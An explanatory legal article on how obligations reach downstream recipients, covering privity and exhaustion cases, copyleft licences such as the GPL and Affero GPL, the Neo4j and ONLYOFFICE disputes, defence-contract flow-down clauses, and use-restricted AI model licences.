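# Obligations that bind every downstream recipient: copyleft, flow-down clauses, re-export rules and AI model licences

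## Why a condition usually stops at the first recipient

A condition on what people may do with a product normally binds only the person who accepted it. Some conditions are designed to bind every downstream recipient, meaning anyone who receives the item, or something made from it, after the first transfer. Copyleft software licences require anyone who distributes a program or a modified version of it to pass on the same freedoms, usually with the source code. Flow-down clauses in government contracts require a contractor to put the same duty into its subcontracts. American export law continues to govern some goods when they are re-exported, or moved from one foreign country to another. More recently, developers of AI models have done the same with use-restricted licences, which forbid listed uses and require recipients to pass the prohibition on.

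In a hypothetical chain of four parties, a developer releases a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, under a licence that forbids covert surveillance. A second firm fine-tunes this open-weight model (trains it further on its own data) and publishes the result. A third firm builds a video-analysis app on the fine-tuned version and runs it on its own servers. A security company subscribes to the app and uses it to secretly follow a client's employees. The security company has never seen the developer's licence and may not know that the developer exists. What, if anything, obliges it to comply?

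In American law, and in the English law from which it grew, the developer's condition does not by default bind the security company. Privacy statutes may well forbid what the company is doing, but they would do so even without the condition. The obstacles to enforcing the condition are the rules about who is party to a contract and what rights a seller keeps after a sale.

### Privity

Privity is the principle that, in general, a contract binds only its parties and only they can enforce it. If the fine-tuning firm accepted the developer's terms, the developer can sue that firm for breaking them, but it cannot sue the security company, which promised it nothing. The app maker's terms of service may repeat the surveillance ban, but then the security company owes that promise to the app maker, which may prefer keeping a paying customer to enforcing the ban. As an exception, the law lets a third-party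 beneficiary enforce a contract, meaning someone outside it whom the parties intended it to benefit. This helps the developer only if firms further down intended their contracts to benefit the developer.

Printing a condition on the product does not make it bind later buyers. Van Houweling (2008), in *The New Servitudes*, a history of restrictions that travel with property, describes a 1904 English case in which the tobacco maker Taddy & Co. printed a minimum retail price on its catalogues, invoices and boxes, with a statement that anyone accepting the goods made a contract with Taddy to respect that price. A retailer called Sterious bought the tobacco from a wholesaler, knew about the notice and sold below the price. The court found no contract between Taddy and Sterious, whatever Taddy might have agreed with the wholesaler, and added that "conditions of this kind do not run with goods".

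AI terms of use have much the same limit. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out that these terms bind, at most, the people who deal with the AI company. If a customer posts a model's output online, a stranger who picks it up there has not agreed to the terms.

### What a seller loses by selling

Ownership rights bind strangers, so a developer might rely on them instead of on a promise, but a sale exhausts many of them. In copyright this is called the first sale rule, and it dates from *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908). A publisher had printed in its books that the retail price was one dollar and that any cheaper sale would infringe the copyright. The US Supreme Court held that the publisher's exclusive right to sell covered only the first sale of each copy, so a buyer could resell it at any price.

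Patent law has a matching rule, called patent exhaustion. The leading modern case is *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), which concerned printer toner cartridges. Lexmark sold cartridges at roughly 20 percent off to customers who agreed by contract to use them once and not to give the empties to anyone but Lexmark. It also fitted a chip to prevent refilling. Other firms bought the empties, bypassed the chip and sold the cartridges refilled. Lexmark had no contract with these firms, so it sued them for patent infringement. The Supreme Court held that Lexmark had exhausted its patent rights in each cartridge by selling it. The single-use term may have been enforceable against the customer as a contract, but it gave Lexmark no patent claim against the refillers. The majority applied the same rule to cartridges Lexmark had sold abroad, and Justice Ginsburg dissented on that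 point.

Exhaustion frees only the particular item sold, so the buyer of a novel may resell that copy but may not print another. Exhaustion also follows only from a sale, not from a licence. The Supreme Court reasoned that a patent owner who licenses a manufacturer is dealing in rights rather than goods, and can therefore grant only some of those rights. SCOTUSblog's report on the ruling traced the distinction to the justices' concern that goods in commerce should not carry "a legal cloud on title".

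Software publishers long ago stopped selling copies and began licensing them instead. Under *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, a customer is a licensee rather than an owner if the publisher calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfer of the software and imposes notable limits on use. An open-weight licence fits that test imperfectly, because it usually lets recipients pass the model on. But the fine-tuning firm and the app maker make new copies, which first sale does not cover, rather than passing on a copy they bought. For models, exhaustion is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than privity, provided that the developer owns something it can license.

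### The argument over restrictions that run with goods

These cases reflect an old dispute over whether goods can carry servitudes, which are restrictions that bind each successive owner. A landowner can bar building on a plot, and the ban then binds the next buyer. In 1858 an English court extended the idea to movable property, but later judges in both countries backed away from it. Zechariah Chafee argued for servitudes on goods in *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels* (1928), but was less enthusiastic when he returned to the subject in 1956.

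The courts' reasons for refusing are disputed. Most of the early cases involved price-fixing, or schemes that tied buyers to the seller's other products. If those practices were the real objection, competition law can now deal with them, and harmless restrictions should stand. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in 1992, when it was willing to let a patent owner enforce a "single use only" label on a medical device as long as the label did not harm competition. Van Houweling thinks this misreads the history, because the courts also worried about restrictions that outlive their purpose and, above all, about the cost of finding and understanding them. Goods are cheap, change hands quickly and have no general register, whereas land changes hands slowly, after a search of public records. In 1917 the Supreme Court said of a notice fixed to record players that "not one purchaser in many would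 read such a notice". The Lexmark decision favours her reading, since a single-use term on a cartridge is not price-fixing and the justices still refused to allow its enforcement under patent law.

Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, argue that such restrictions should be enforced against later buyers, with registries and new technology to give notice and renewal fees to clear away obsolete restrictions. Sellers are already attaching software-style terms to ordinary goods, as D'Onfro (2024) describes in *Contract-wrapped property*. A licence file distributed with a model's weights can easily give notice to anyone who downloads them, but the security company at the end of the chain downloads nothing and so never sees the file.

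### Licence and contract, condition and promise

A licence is a right owner's permission to do something the owner could otherwise stop, while a contract is an exchange of promises. One document is often both. A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Copyright is "a right against the world", as the Ninth Circuit put it in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), quoting an earlier decision. The owner can therefore sue someone for infringement if they copy a protected work without permission, even if they never agreed to anything.

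A licence term that limits the permission is a condition, and breaking it can infringe copyright. Any other term is a promise (American courts say "covenant"), and breaking it is only a breach of contract. In an example the Ninth Circuit borrowed, a copyright owner lets someone make one copy of a book on the understanding that they will not read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but making one copy and reading to the end would only break the promise, because copyright gives nobody a right to control reading.

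The dispute concerned *World of Warcraft*, an online game whose terms of use forbade bots, programs that play on the user's behalf. MDY sold a bot called Glider, and Blizzard, the game's publisher, argued that players who used it infringed its copyright. The court disagreed, because a licensee infringes only by going beyond the licence in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and Glider neither altered nor copied the game. It made no difference that a computer copies the game into memory whenever it runs. The judges observed that if this copying were enough, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by making the licence conditional on users avoiding it. Blizzard kept a claim under state law that MDY had wrongly induced players to break their contracts, and the court sent that claim to trial. Such a claim can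 reach an outsider, but only one who knowingly encourages a breach, which is not the security company's situation.

Two years earlier an open-source author, Robert Jacobsen, had done better. He managed a project that gave away software for programming the chips in model trains. A competitor allegedly used some of the project's files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any record of the changes. The trial court treated this as only a breach of contract and refused an injunction. The Federal Circuit rejected that reading in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The licence allowed people to modify and distribute the files "provided that" they met its terms, and those words ordinarily create a condition. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011), a law firm's commentary, says the two results are probably consistent because Jacobsen's terms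 governed modification and distribution, which copyright reserves to the owner, while Blizzard's governed behaviour during play.

The remedies for a breach depend on whether the claim is made under contract or copyright. Contract damages generally stop at the claimant's actual loss, and both sides in Jacobsen's case conceded that his might be impossible to calculate. A copyright claimant can seek an injunction and, instead of proving loss, statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. A developer whose model ends up in a surveillance product has probably lost no money, so a contract claim may be worth very little to it, even against a firm that signed the contract.

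The surveillance licence combines two kinds of limit that these cases treat differently. The duty to attach the same terms when passing on the model limits distribution, much like the terms enforced in Jacobsen, while the ban on covert surveillance limits conduct, much like the ban on bots. The security company only sends video to someone else's server, so it neither copies nor distributes the model. Patent law would suit a use ban better, because a patent includes the right to stop others *using* an invention. In a 1938 case that Van Houweling describes, a manufacturer licensed to make amplifiers for radio sold some for use in cinemas, and the Supreme Court held that the buyer, who knew of the limit, infringed too.

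### Three ways round

A property right is the most direct way to bind recipients who have no contract with the owner, because infringement requires no agreement. Copyleft relies on copyright for this, and each recipient takes a licence straight from the original author. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. If it does not, recipients need no copyright licence to use the weights, and losing the licence for breaking its conditions would not make them infringers.

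A chain of contracts works within privity. Each party promises to obtain the same promise from the next, as flow-down clauses require, and if one party fails to do so, those after it are not bound. In *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman* (1907), another of Van Houweling's cases, a medicine maker sold only to wholesalers who agreed to supply only approved retailers, who had agreed to its prices. A retailer outside the scheme obtained the medicine and undercut those prices. The court refused to enforce the restrictions against the retailer, even though it knew about them.

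A statute can bind later recipients without relying on ownership or consent, because a legislature can put the duty on whoever has the item. Re-export rules do this for goods that have already left the United States. Henderson and Lemley favour statute for AI as well, because they think legislatures, not private firms, should separate good uses from bad. A statute can also require developers to impose conditions by contract. Under California's AI Transparency Act, providers must contractually require licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act itself then obliges the licensee to stop using the system.

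### Enforceability and leakage

Each of these mechanisms can be judged on enforceability and leakage. A condition is enforceable if its author, or a public authority, could win a case against a distant recipient who breaks it. Leakage is the share of transfers in which someone drops the obligation, ignores it or never learns of it. Legal analysis can settle whether a condition is enforceable, but measuring leakage requires counting transfers. Leakage also depends on things a court never considers, such as whether anyone reads the licence file or checks compliance.

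Autodesk's dispute with Timothy Vernor shows that a condition can hold up in court and still fail in practice. Autodesk had licensed ten copies of its design software to an architecture firm. The firm later upgraded for $495 a copy, against $3,750 for a new licence, on terms that required it to destroy the old copies. Instead, it sold some of them to Vernor at an office sale, with the activation codes written on the boxes, and he listed them on eBay. Vernor had never agreed to Autodesk's licence, but the Ninth Circuit held that he could not rely on first sale because the firm had never owned the copies it sold him. Yet the condition had already failed at the first transfer, when a customer that had expressly accepted it sold the copies anyway, and at least two of them seem to have gone on to new buyers for about $600 each. Autodesk learned of the sales only because Vernor advertised them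 publicly.

A condition can also be followed by every recipient without binding them. The one-dollar notice was printed in the Bobbs-Merrill books, so booksellers could not easily miss it. If every shop had kept to the price, out of habit or to stay on good terms with the publisher, there would have been no leakage, but the publisher still could not have enforced the notice against a shop that ignored it.

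Model licences may do badly on both counts. Henderson and Lemley noted in 2024 that the licences of openly available image generators almost universally prohibited making sexual images of people without their consent. They also noted that people used the models to make such images anyway, and that no developer had sued over it. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue, as a public authority, over websites that misused such models.

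## Using copyright: how copyleft licences reach every recipient

The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). The Free Software Foundation, a nonprofit founded by the programmer Richard Stallman, released version 1 in 1989, version 2 in 1991 and version 3 in 2007. Version 2 still governs the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system in most routers, servers and Android phones. The GPL relies on copyright rather than on a promise, and permits anyone who meets its conditions to copy, change and distribute the program.

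### The terms, step by step

Running a GPL program or changing it in private creates no duties. Under version 2, reproduced in SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, a company can rewrite a program for its own staff and keep the changes secret. Its duties begin when it distributes a copy. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* replaces "distribute" with "convey", which covers any act that enables other people to make or receive copies. Version 3 still allows a company to send its modified program to a contractor who works on it exclusively for that company, without releasing it to anyone else.

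A distributor must include the licence text, keep the copyright notices and mark the files it has changed. It must also license the whole modified work to everyone under the GPL, free of charge. It may sell copies at any price, but it may not charge for the licence.

Most customers receive a program as a binary, the compiled form that a computer runs but people can barely read. Under version 2, anyone who distributes a binary commercially must either supply the source code with it or enclose a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply the source to anyone who asks, for no more than the cost of copying. People who pass on a binary noncommercially may forward the offer they received. The source must be in the form programmers prefer for making changes, and must include the scripts that control compilation and installation. For consumer products, version 3 also requires any keys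 a customer needs to install a modified version, so a manufacturer cannot publish the source and then lock the device against changes.

Whenever someone passes on a program licensed under the GPL, the recipient automatically gets a licence directly from the original author, under section 6 of version 2 or section 10 of version 3. The same sections forbid distributors to impose "any further restrictions" on the rights the licence grants, such as a royalty or a duty of confidentiality. A distributor that cannot meet the GPL's terms because of a court order or another contract may not distribute the program at all.

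Recipients do not have to accept the GPL, because they have not signed it, but nothing else permits them to modify or distribute the program. A distributor that denies having agreed to the terms therefore admits that it had no permission, and it cannot defend itself by arguing that it has no contract with the copyright holder (lack of privity).

Breaking the terms of the GPL automatically ends the violator's rights under it. Version 2 has no procedure for restoring them, so on a strict reading, a company that forgot to publish some source code and later published it would still need every copyright holder to restore its rights. The Linux kernel has thousands of copyright holders. Version 3 added a cure period, under which a violator who stops gets its licence back provisionally, and keeps it permanently if the copyright holder sends no notice within 60 days of the violation ending. A first-time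 violator who does receive a notice keeps the licence by fixing the problem within 30 days.

### Why the licence comes straight from the author

Suppose a router maker ships a GPL program without the source code, and a second firm copies the software from that router into its own product. The router maker loses its licence, but the second firm keeps its own for as long as it complies, because that licence comes directly from the program's author. If the second firm had only a sublicence from the router maker, it might lose its permission too. Version 3 of the GPL forbids sublicensing because the direct licence makes it unnecessary.

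The duties still bind the second firm if the router maker has breached them. If the second firm also withholds the source, the author can sue it for infringement without showing that it agreed to anything. This is true even if the router maker deleted the licence file and claimed the software as its own. The second firm then has no reason to suspect a problem, but it is still copying without meeting the conditions, and under American law innocent copying is infringement.

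The direct licence can make the GPL enforceable against every distributor in a chain, but it does not ensure that any of them complies or passes on the source code. If the router maker keeps the source, the second firm has permission to distribute the program but cannot meet the conditions, so it must find the source elsewhere or stop shipping. The GPL expressly relieves distributors of responsibility for other people's compliance, which leaves enforcement to the copyright holders unless customers can sue for the source as third-party beneficiaries. That question is at issue in the Software Freedom Conservancy's case against the television maker Vizio.

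### What Jacobsen v. Katzer settled

The GPL works in this way only if courts treat its terms as conditions rather than promises. The leading American decision, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, was a dispute between two model-train competitors over a different open-source licence, the Artistic License. The trial court read that licence's terms as promises, partly because it considered the licence "intentionally broad", according to a summary by Stanford CIS (2008). The Federal Circuit held that they were conditions. It could point to the words "provided that" and to the licence's opening, which declared an intent to state the "conditions" for copying.

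This mattered because Jacobsen wanted an injunction before trial, which required him to show irreparable harm. At the time, Ninth Circuit law let a court presume such harm in a copyright case if the claimant was likely to win. *Copying Of Open Source Software In Violation Of Artistic Licence*, by the law firm Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein, explains that he could not have used that presumption if the terms had been mere promises. The presumption could decide the case for an author who gives software away and has no lost sales to point to.

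The Federal Circuit did not grant Jacobsen an injunction. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Rare Copyright Decision, Federal Circuit Affirms Enforceability of Open Source License* (2008), Katzer appeared to have conceded that he had not complied, but the trial court had made no findings on whether Jacobsen was likely to win, so the Federal Circuit sent the case back for those findings. The Federal Circuit is mainly a patent court, and it heard the appeal only because Jacobsen had also challenged a patent. Its reading of Ninth Circuit law is persuasive but does not bind the courts of that circuit. The Ninth Circuit abandoned the presumption of irreparable harm in 2011. Authors can still get an injunction under copyright, but it is harder now that they must prove the harm.

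The reasoning fits the GPL well, because version 2 also grants its permissions "provided that" distributors meet listed "conditions". Its duties apply to copying, modifying and distributing, which copyright reserves to the owner, so it also passes the test that the Ninth Circuit later applied to the *World of Warcraft* bots.

### Where the obligation stops

The GPL relies on copyright, so its reach depends on what is legally part of the same work. Version 2 covers the program and any "work based on the Program", meaning a work that contains some of it or is otherwise a derivative work under copyright law. It does not cover independent code that its owner distributes separately. Putting two unrelated programs on one disk is "mere aggregation" and does not extend the GPL from one to the other.

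#### Linking

The hard cases concern libraries, collections of code that other programs use. A programmer can link a library statically, which copies it into the finished program, or dynamically, which joins the two only when the program runs. *GPL the Linking Debate* (Society for Computers and Law, 2007) reports the Free Software Foundation's view that any program linking to a GPL library by either method must itself be under the GPL. The article disputes this view and notes that the Foundation is not a court.

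ifrOSS's *When does independently developed software have to be licensed under the GPL?*, guidance from a German institute for open-source law, looks instead at how closely the two pieces of software fit together. Programs that communicate through the ordinary channels between independent programs, such as command-line arguments or network sockets, normally remain separate. If the combination affects the structure of the components, one may be a derivative of the other.

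American law has since moved further from the Foundation's position. In a 2024 case between Oracle and Rimini, a firm that supports Oracle's software, the Ninth Circuit held that working with another program does not by itself make software a derivative work. Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing* explains that this can be true even of software that works *only* with the other program, as long as it neither copies nor incorporates any of that program. A company that distributes only its own program, and leaves customers to obtain the GPL library, now has a good argument that it has no obligations under the GPL. It does not have this argument if it links the library statically, because its binary then contains the library.

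Authors who want proprietary programs to use their libraries can avoid the dispute by choosing the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). It keeps the library under copyleft but lets a program that links to it stay proprietary. Anyone who distributes such a program must provide the library's source, including any changes, and enable customers to run the program with a modified version of the library. The program's terms must also allow customers to modify it for their own use and to reverse-engineer it to debug those modifications.

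#### Use over a network

A company that runs a modified GPL program on its own servers gives customers the program's results but no copy of the program. Version 3 of the GPL expressly excludes this from "conveying", so the company doesn't have to give anyone the source. The Free Software Foundation wrote the Affero GPL, which shares most of its text with version 3, for such cases. Section 13 of the *GNU Affero General Public License version 3*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, requires anyone who modifies the program to prominently offer the modified source, free of charge, to every user who interacts with the program over a network.

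Section 13 imposes the duty to offer source code only on those who modify the program, which requires the copyright owner's permission. An operator that runs an unmodified copy owes its users nothing under this section. If the video-analysis app in the surveillance example were a modified Affero GPL program, its maker would have to offer the source code to the security company, but the company could still use the service to follow employees.

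#### Rewriting

Copyright protects the way a programmer has written code but not what the code does, so anyone may write a new program with the same functions. Writing a replacement used to cost so much that complying with copyleft was usually cheaper. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that AI coding tools have removed this cost barrier for small libraries and are eroding it for larger ones. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintained the text-encoding library chardet, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days, then replaced its LGPL terms with the MIT licence, which has no copyleft. A software comparison found less than 1.3 percent structural overlap with earlier versions. Mark Pilgrim, the library's original author, objected that Blanchard had worked on the old code for a decade and could not claim to have written the new version independently.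 The dispute had not reached a court when Hatta wrote. The low overlap helps Blanchard, but a court could still find infringement if the new code closely followed the old code's structure.

### A worked example: a home security camera

A manufacturer sells a camera that contains a Linux kernel under version 2 of the GPL, a standard C library under the LGPL and the manufacturer's own motion-detection program. The manufacturer has changed the kernel to support the camera's image sensor and links the detection program to the library dynamically.

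For the kernel, the manufacturer must include the licence and either the source or a written offer, valid for three years, to supply it. The source must include the sensor changes and the build and installation scripts. Unlike version 3, version 2 does not expressly require the manufacturer to hand over signing keys, so whether the manufacturer may block modified kernels is open to argument.

A company that sells a camera containing an LGPL library must provide the library's source and let customers substitute a modified version. A standard ban on reverse engineering in the camera's terms of sale would break the LGPL unless it had an exception for debugging such changes.

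The detection program's source code can stay secret because the program runs separately and uses the kernel's services through ordinary system calls. The kernel's developers state in their licence file that they do not treat such programs as derivative works. Storing everything on one memory chip is only aggregation, which does not bring the program under the kernel's licence.

Small design changes would alter this result. If engineers compiled the detection code into the kernel for speed, they would have to release that code under the GPL. If they swapped the LGPL library for a GPL one, the Foundation would expect them to release the detection program under the GPL too. The Rimini decision would help the manufacturer less here than it helps a firm that ships only its own code, because every camera contains a copy of the library and the manufacturer needs the library author's permission to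 distribute it. If the manufacturer moved the detection to its own servers and ran a modified program there, it would have to offer customers the source if the program were under the Affero GPL, but not if it were under the ordinary GPL.

Customers may copy, change and redistribute the kernel under a licence from its authors. They may also run it for any purpose, including secretly filming a tenant, and the manufacturer cannot add a term to the kernel's licence to forbid that.

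### Why a use restriction cannot be added to GPL code

A manufacturer that added a surveillance ban to the kernel would be imposing a further restriction, and would lose its own right to distribute the kernel. Version 3 deals with added terms in more detail. Its section 7 lets people who contribute material attach six kinds of extra requirement to that material. They may

- change the warranty and liability disclaimers;
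- require recipients to preserve legal notices or author attributions;
- forbid misrepresentation of the material's origin;
- limit the use of authors' names in publicity;
- decline to grant trademark rights;
- require distributors who promise their customers more than the licence does to indemnify the authors.

None of these added requirements limits what people may do with the program. Any other is a "further restriction", and a recipient who finds one attached to the program "may remove that term".

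The removal clause addressed a problem with version 2 that Bradley Kühn, who had some involvement in drafting version 3, describes in Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026). A vendor would put the GPL in one file and, in another, a note saying that the GPL applied but commercial redistribution was prohibited. Kühn says users of such software were stuck because they had to follow the strictest reading of the contradictory terms.

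An author who owns all the copyright in a program can choose a different licence and forbid any use that the law lets them forbid. The dispute is over authors who add a ban to the GPL's text and present the two together. The database company Neo4j did this by combining the Affero GPL with the Commons Clause, a rider that bans selling the software. PureThink, a former business partner, and its co-defendants removed the rider, renamed the program ONgDB and advertised it as free and open source.

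Neo4j sued, and the trial court sided with it. The court noted that the licence defines "you" as the licensee (quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*). On that reading, "you may not impose any further restrictions" binds the people who receive the program but not the company that first licensed it. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction on the same reasoning. It called the "free and open-source" claim "literally false" because section 7 let recipients remove only restrictions that an earlier licensee had added. The judges marked the decision as not precedent (Mitchell 2022).

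The courts' reading fits the ban on imposing restrictions better than the right to remove them. The removal sentence covers any further restriction in the program "as you received it", without specifying who added it. In its 2023 order in *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al*, the Northern District of California itself described section 7 without the limit the courts read into it. However, a company that adds a specific ban to a general licence plainly does not mean to permit what it bans, and courts often prefer the specific term.

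PureThink's side appealed again, this time challenging more than the preliminary injunction. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) argues that recipients may remove restrictions even when the original licensor added them. The Free Software Foundation announced its own brief in March 2025. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled since. Until it does, an author who adds a use ban to version 3 cannot be sure that the ban is enforceable, and one who wants a ban would do better to write a separate licence. However, nobody could then distribute the program combined with other people's GPL code, because they could not meet both sets of terms.

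A dispute that began in March 2026 also turned on whether recipients may remove added terms, though these terms concerned branding rather than use. In 2021 ONLYOFFICE, an office suite under the Affero GPL, had added terms that required distributors to keep its logo and gave them no right to use its trademarks. The cloud-software company Nextcloud and other European firms released a modified version, Euro-Office, without the logo requirement, and ONLYOFFICE accused them of breaking the licence. The news site anoni.net reports Nextcloud's reply in *Offline editing in the Nextcloud Office desktop app and the licensing dispute* (2026). Nextcloud said that the terms contradicted each other, because they required it to display a logo it had no right to use, and that section 7 of the licence allowed it to remove such restrictions.

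The trademark term is probably allowed. The Free Software Foundation said when drafting version 3 that it did not object to such terms, because they add nothing to the limits trademark law already sets. The logo rule is harder to defend, since the licence allows it only if a logo counts as a reasonable author attribution. But under the Ninth Circuit's 2022 reading, Nextcloud could not remove the rule even if it was a further restriction, because ONLYOFFICE is the original licensor.

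In May ONLYOFFICE published a guide with terms that fit section 7 more easily. Under these terms, modified versions must name ONLYOFFICE as the original developer and carry their own branding. Nextcloud's chief executive said that month that the conflict was over, but ONLYOFFICE's commercial director denied any agreement. Nextcloud wrote in August that ONLYOFFICE had changed its licence and that Euro-Office would update its code to match. By 30 November ONLYOFFICE had published nothing to confirm the proposal Nextcloud described.

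## Using contracts: how flow-down clauses pass from tier to tier

A government that buys a radar relies on flow-down clauses to control its suppliers' computer systems. It cannot use a licence, as a software author can, because it owns no copyright in those systems. The clauses start with the prime contractor, the firm the government deals with directly.

One of the most widely used American flow-down clauses is clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which contains the defence department's additions to the general federal purchasing rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The clause protects "covered defense information", unclassified but sensitive material such as engineering drawings of military equipment. The government has been rewriting both sets of rules since 2025. While it drafts formal amendments, agencies issue instructions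 called class deviations, which tell their contracting officers to use new text. The current text of clause 7012 is in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued by the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself.

### Following clause 7012 down the chain

Suppose the US Navy orders a radar from a prime contractor. The prime contractor buys the antenna from a first-tier subcontractor, which orders metal housings from a machine shop. The machine shop sends the housings to a coating firm, a third-tier supplier that needs the Navy's drawings to know which surfaces to coat.

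Any firm bound by the clause must protect the computer systems that hold the drawings, generally by meeting the federal standard NIST SP 800-171. The firm must also report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report.

Paragraph (m) passes these duties down the chain by requiring the contractor to "include this clause, including this paragraph (m)," in certain subcontracts. Without the words "including this paragraph (m)," the prime contractor would have to impose the security duties on the antenna maker, but the antenna maker would not have to impose them on anyone. Because the subcontract also contains paragraph (m), the antenna maker promises the prime contractor that it will bind the machine shop. The machine shop makes the antenna maker the same promise about the coating firm, so the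 Navy does not need to know how many tiers there are.

Each firm must copy the clause "without alteration, except to identify the parties". This keeps a supplier from negotiating a weaker version, which the next supplier might weaken further.

A subcontract must include the clause if the supplier is providing support that the government has designated as critical to moving or supplying its forces, or if the work involves covered defense information. In the second case, the firm placing the order decides whether the information its supplier needs still counts as covered, and consults the government's contracting officer if necessary. If the machine shop can describe the coating without sending the drawings or any other covered information, it may not need to pass on the clause. If it sends the drawings but wrongly decides that they no longer need protection, the duty to protect them does not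 pass to the supplier.

The department instructs contracting officers to leave the clause out of contracts that are *solely* for off-the-shelf products, which sellers offer to the government in the same form as to the public. But paragraph (m) has no exemption for these products and expressly covers subcontracts for commercial products. A machine shop buying standard screws can usually omit the clause because the screw maker needs no covered information. But if the shop sends the screw maker a Navy drawing and asks for a special version, it must include the clause.

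Subcontractors report cyber incidents directly to the department rather than through the contractors above them. If hackers break into the coating firm's system, the firm reports it to the department, which assigns an incident number. The coating firm gives only that number to the machine shop, which passes it on to the prime contractor.

### Certification, and the list for commercial suppliers

Clause 7012 lets a firm pass on the duty without checking whether its supplier can meet it. A newer clause, *252.204-7021 Contractor Compliance With the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025), adds that check. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a defence programme, grades contractors' security at three levels. Before awarding a subcontract that involves government information, a contractor must ensure that the supplier has a current CMMC status at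 the right level. The level depends on what the supplier will handle, so the duty can become lighter further down the supply chain. Contractors must also pass on this clause, but they need only insert its "substance", and the flow-down paragraph itself excludes off-the-shelf items.

The 2025–2026 rewrite left both flow-down paragraphs largely intact. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* describes the changes as mostly nominal. The department moved the surrounding instructions to a new part of the DFARS but kept 7012's number. A companion clause on security assessments changed from 252.204-7020 to 252.240-7997, so a subcontract template that cites clauses only by number may now cite the wrong one.

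The certification programme has changed more. The Department of War suspended its second phase in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), an announcement dated 13 July. That phase was due to begin on 10 November and would have expanded the use of outside assessors. Self-assessments continue. The law firm Schwabe stresses in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* that contractors must still pass clause 7012 to their subcontractors. In October a department task force outlined further steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

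The suspension also shows a weakness of contract chains. The department told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts, but changing a prime contract does not normally change the subcontracts under it. The prime contractor must amend its agreement with the antenna maker, which must amend its agreement with the machine shop, and so on. Until a supplier's own contract is amended, it may still owe its customer a certificate that the government no longer requires.

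*52.244-6 Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025) contains the general list of flow-down clauses for commercial purchases across the federal government. The version in the published code has 24 clauses, many of which apply only in certain circumstances. They include bans on Kaspersky software and human trafficking. The contractor must include the list's terms in its own subcontracts, along with the paragraph that requires this, so its subcontractors must do the same.

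Clause 52.244-6 also limits what contractors pass on. Beyond the listed clauses, they may add only "a minimal number of additional clauses", and only those they need to meet their own obligations. Cautious prime contractors might otherwise copy every clause in their contracts into every purchase order, including clauses irrelevant to the supplier. The defence department had a stricter version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Subcontracts for Commercial Products or Commercial Services* (2026), which generally barred contractors from adding federal clauses to commercial subcontracts unless the rules called for them. The GPL's ban on further restrictions also limits added terms, but it protects the recipient's freedom to use the software rather than the supplier's time.

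The published version of 52.244-6 may not match what a new contract contains. It still lists an equal-opportunity clause based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Agencies have meanwhile adopted rewritten text by deviation. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 44 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) keeps a section and a clause for commercial subcontracts. The defence department has used its own replacement, 252.244-7999, since February 2026.

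Formal amendment of the FAR has only begun. The four proposed rules listed by the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy did not include Part 44, which covers subcontracting. They do address which clauses pass to commercial subcontractors, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The officials drafting the rules are also considering renumbering every FAR clause. Until they finish, anyone checking a duty has to read the clause as it appears in the contract.

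### When a firm leaves the clause out

Suppose the antenna maker orders the housings on its standard purchase form and forgets to include clause 7012. The machine shop has then promised nothing about cybersecurity and has no reason to ask the coating firm for a promise. If hackers steal the drawings from the coating firm, the Navy cannot sue either company for breach of contract because it has no contract with them. The antenna maker has a contract with the machine shop, but that contract omits the clause.

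A firm that deletes a flow-down clause releases everyone below it from the obligation, unless someone further down adds the clause again. With copyleft, later recipients remain bound even if a distributor deletes the licence.

The Navy has to seek a remedy from the prime contractor. Contract law generally keeps a contractor responsible for work it hands to someone else, so the prime contractor cannot defend against a claim about the radar by blaming a supplier. But its liability for the missing clause depends partly on the wording. Paragraph (m) requires the prime contractor to "include" the clause in its subcontracts. If it did that properly, it can argue that it kept its promise and that only the antenna maker broke one. That argument is harder to make under the certification clause, because the contractor must "ensure all subcontractors and suppliers" complete a yearly affirmation that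 they comply.

A separate clause backs the duty with a financial penalty. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44*, many prime contractors must run a purchasing system that ensures all applicable subcontracts contain the required clauses. If the department finds serious weaknesses and disapproves the system, it can withhold payments from the prime contractor without proving that a leak caused any particular loss. It still depends on audits to find missing clauses, and it gains no contractual claim against the coating firm.

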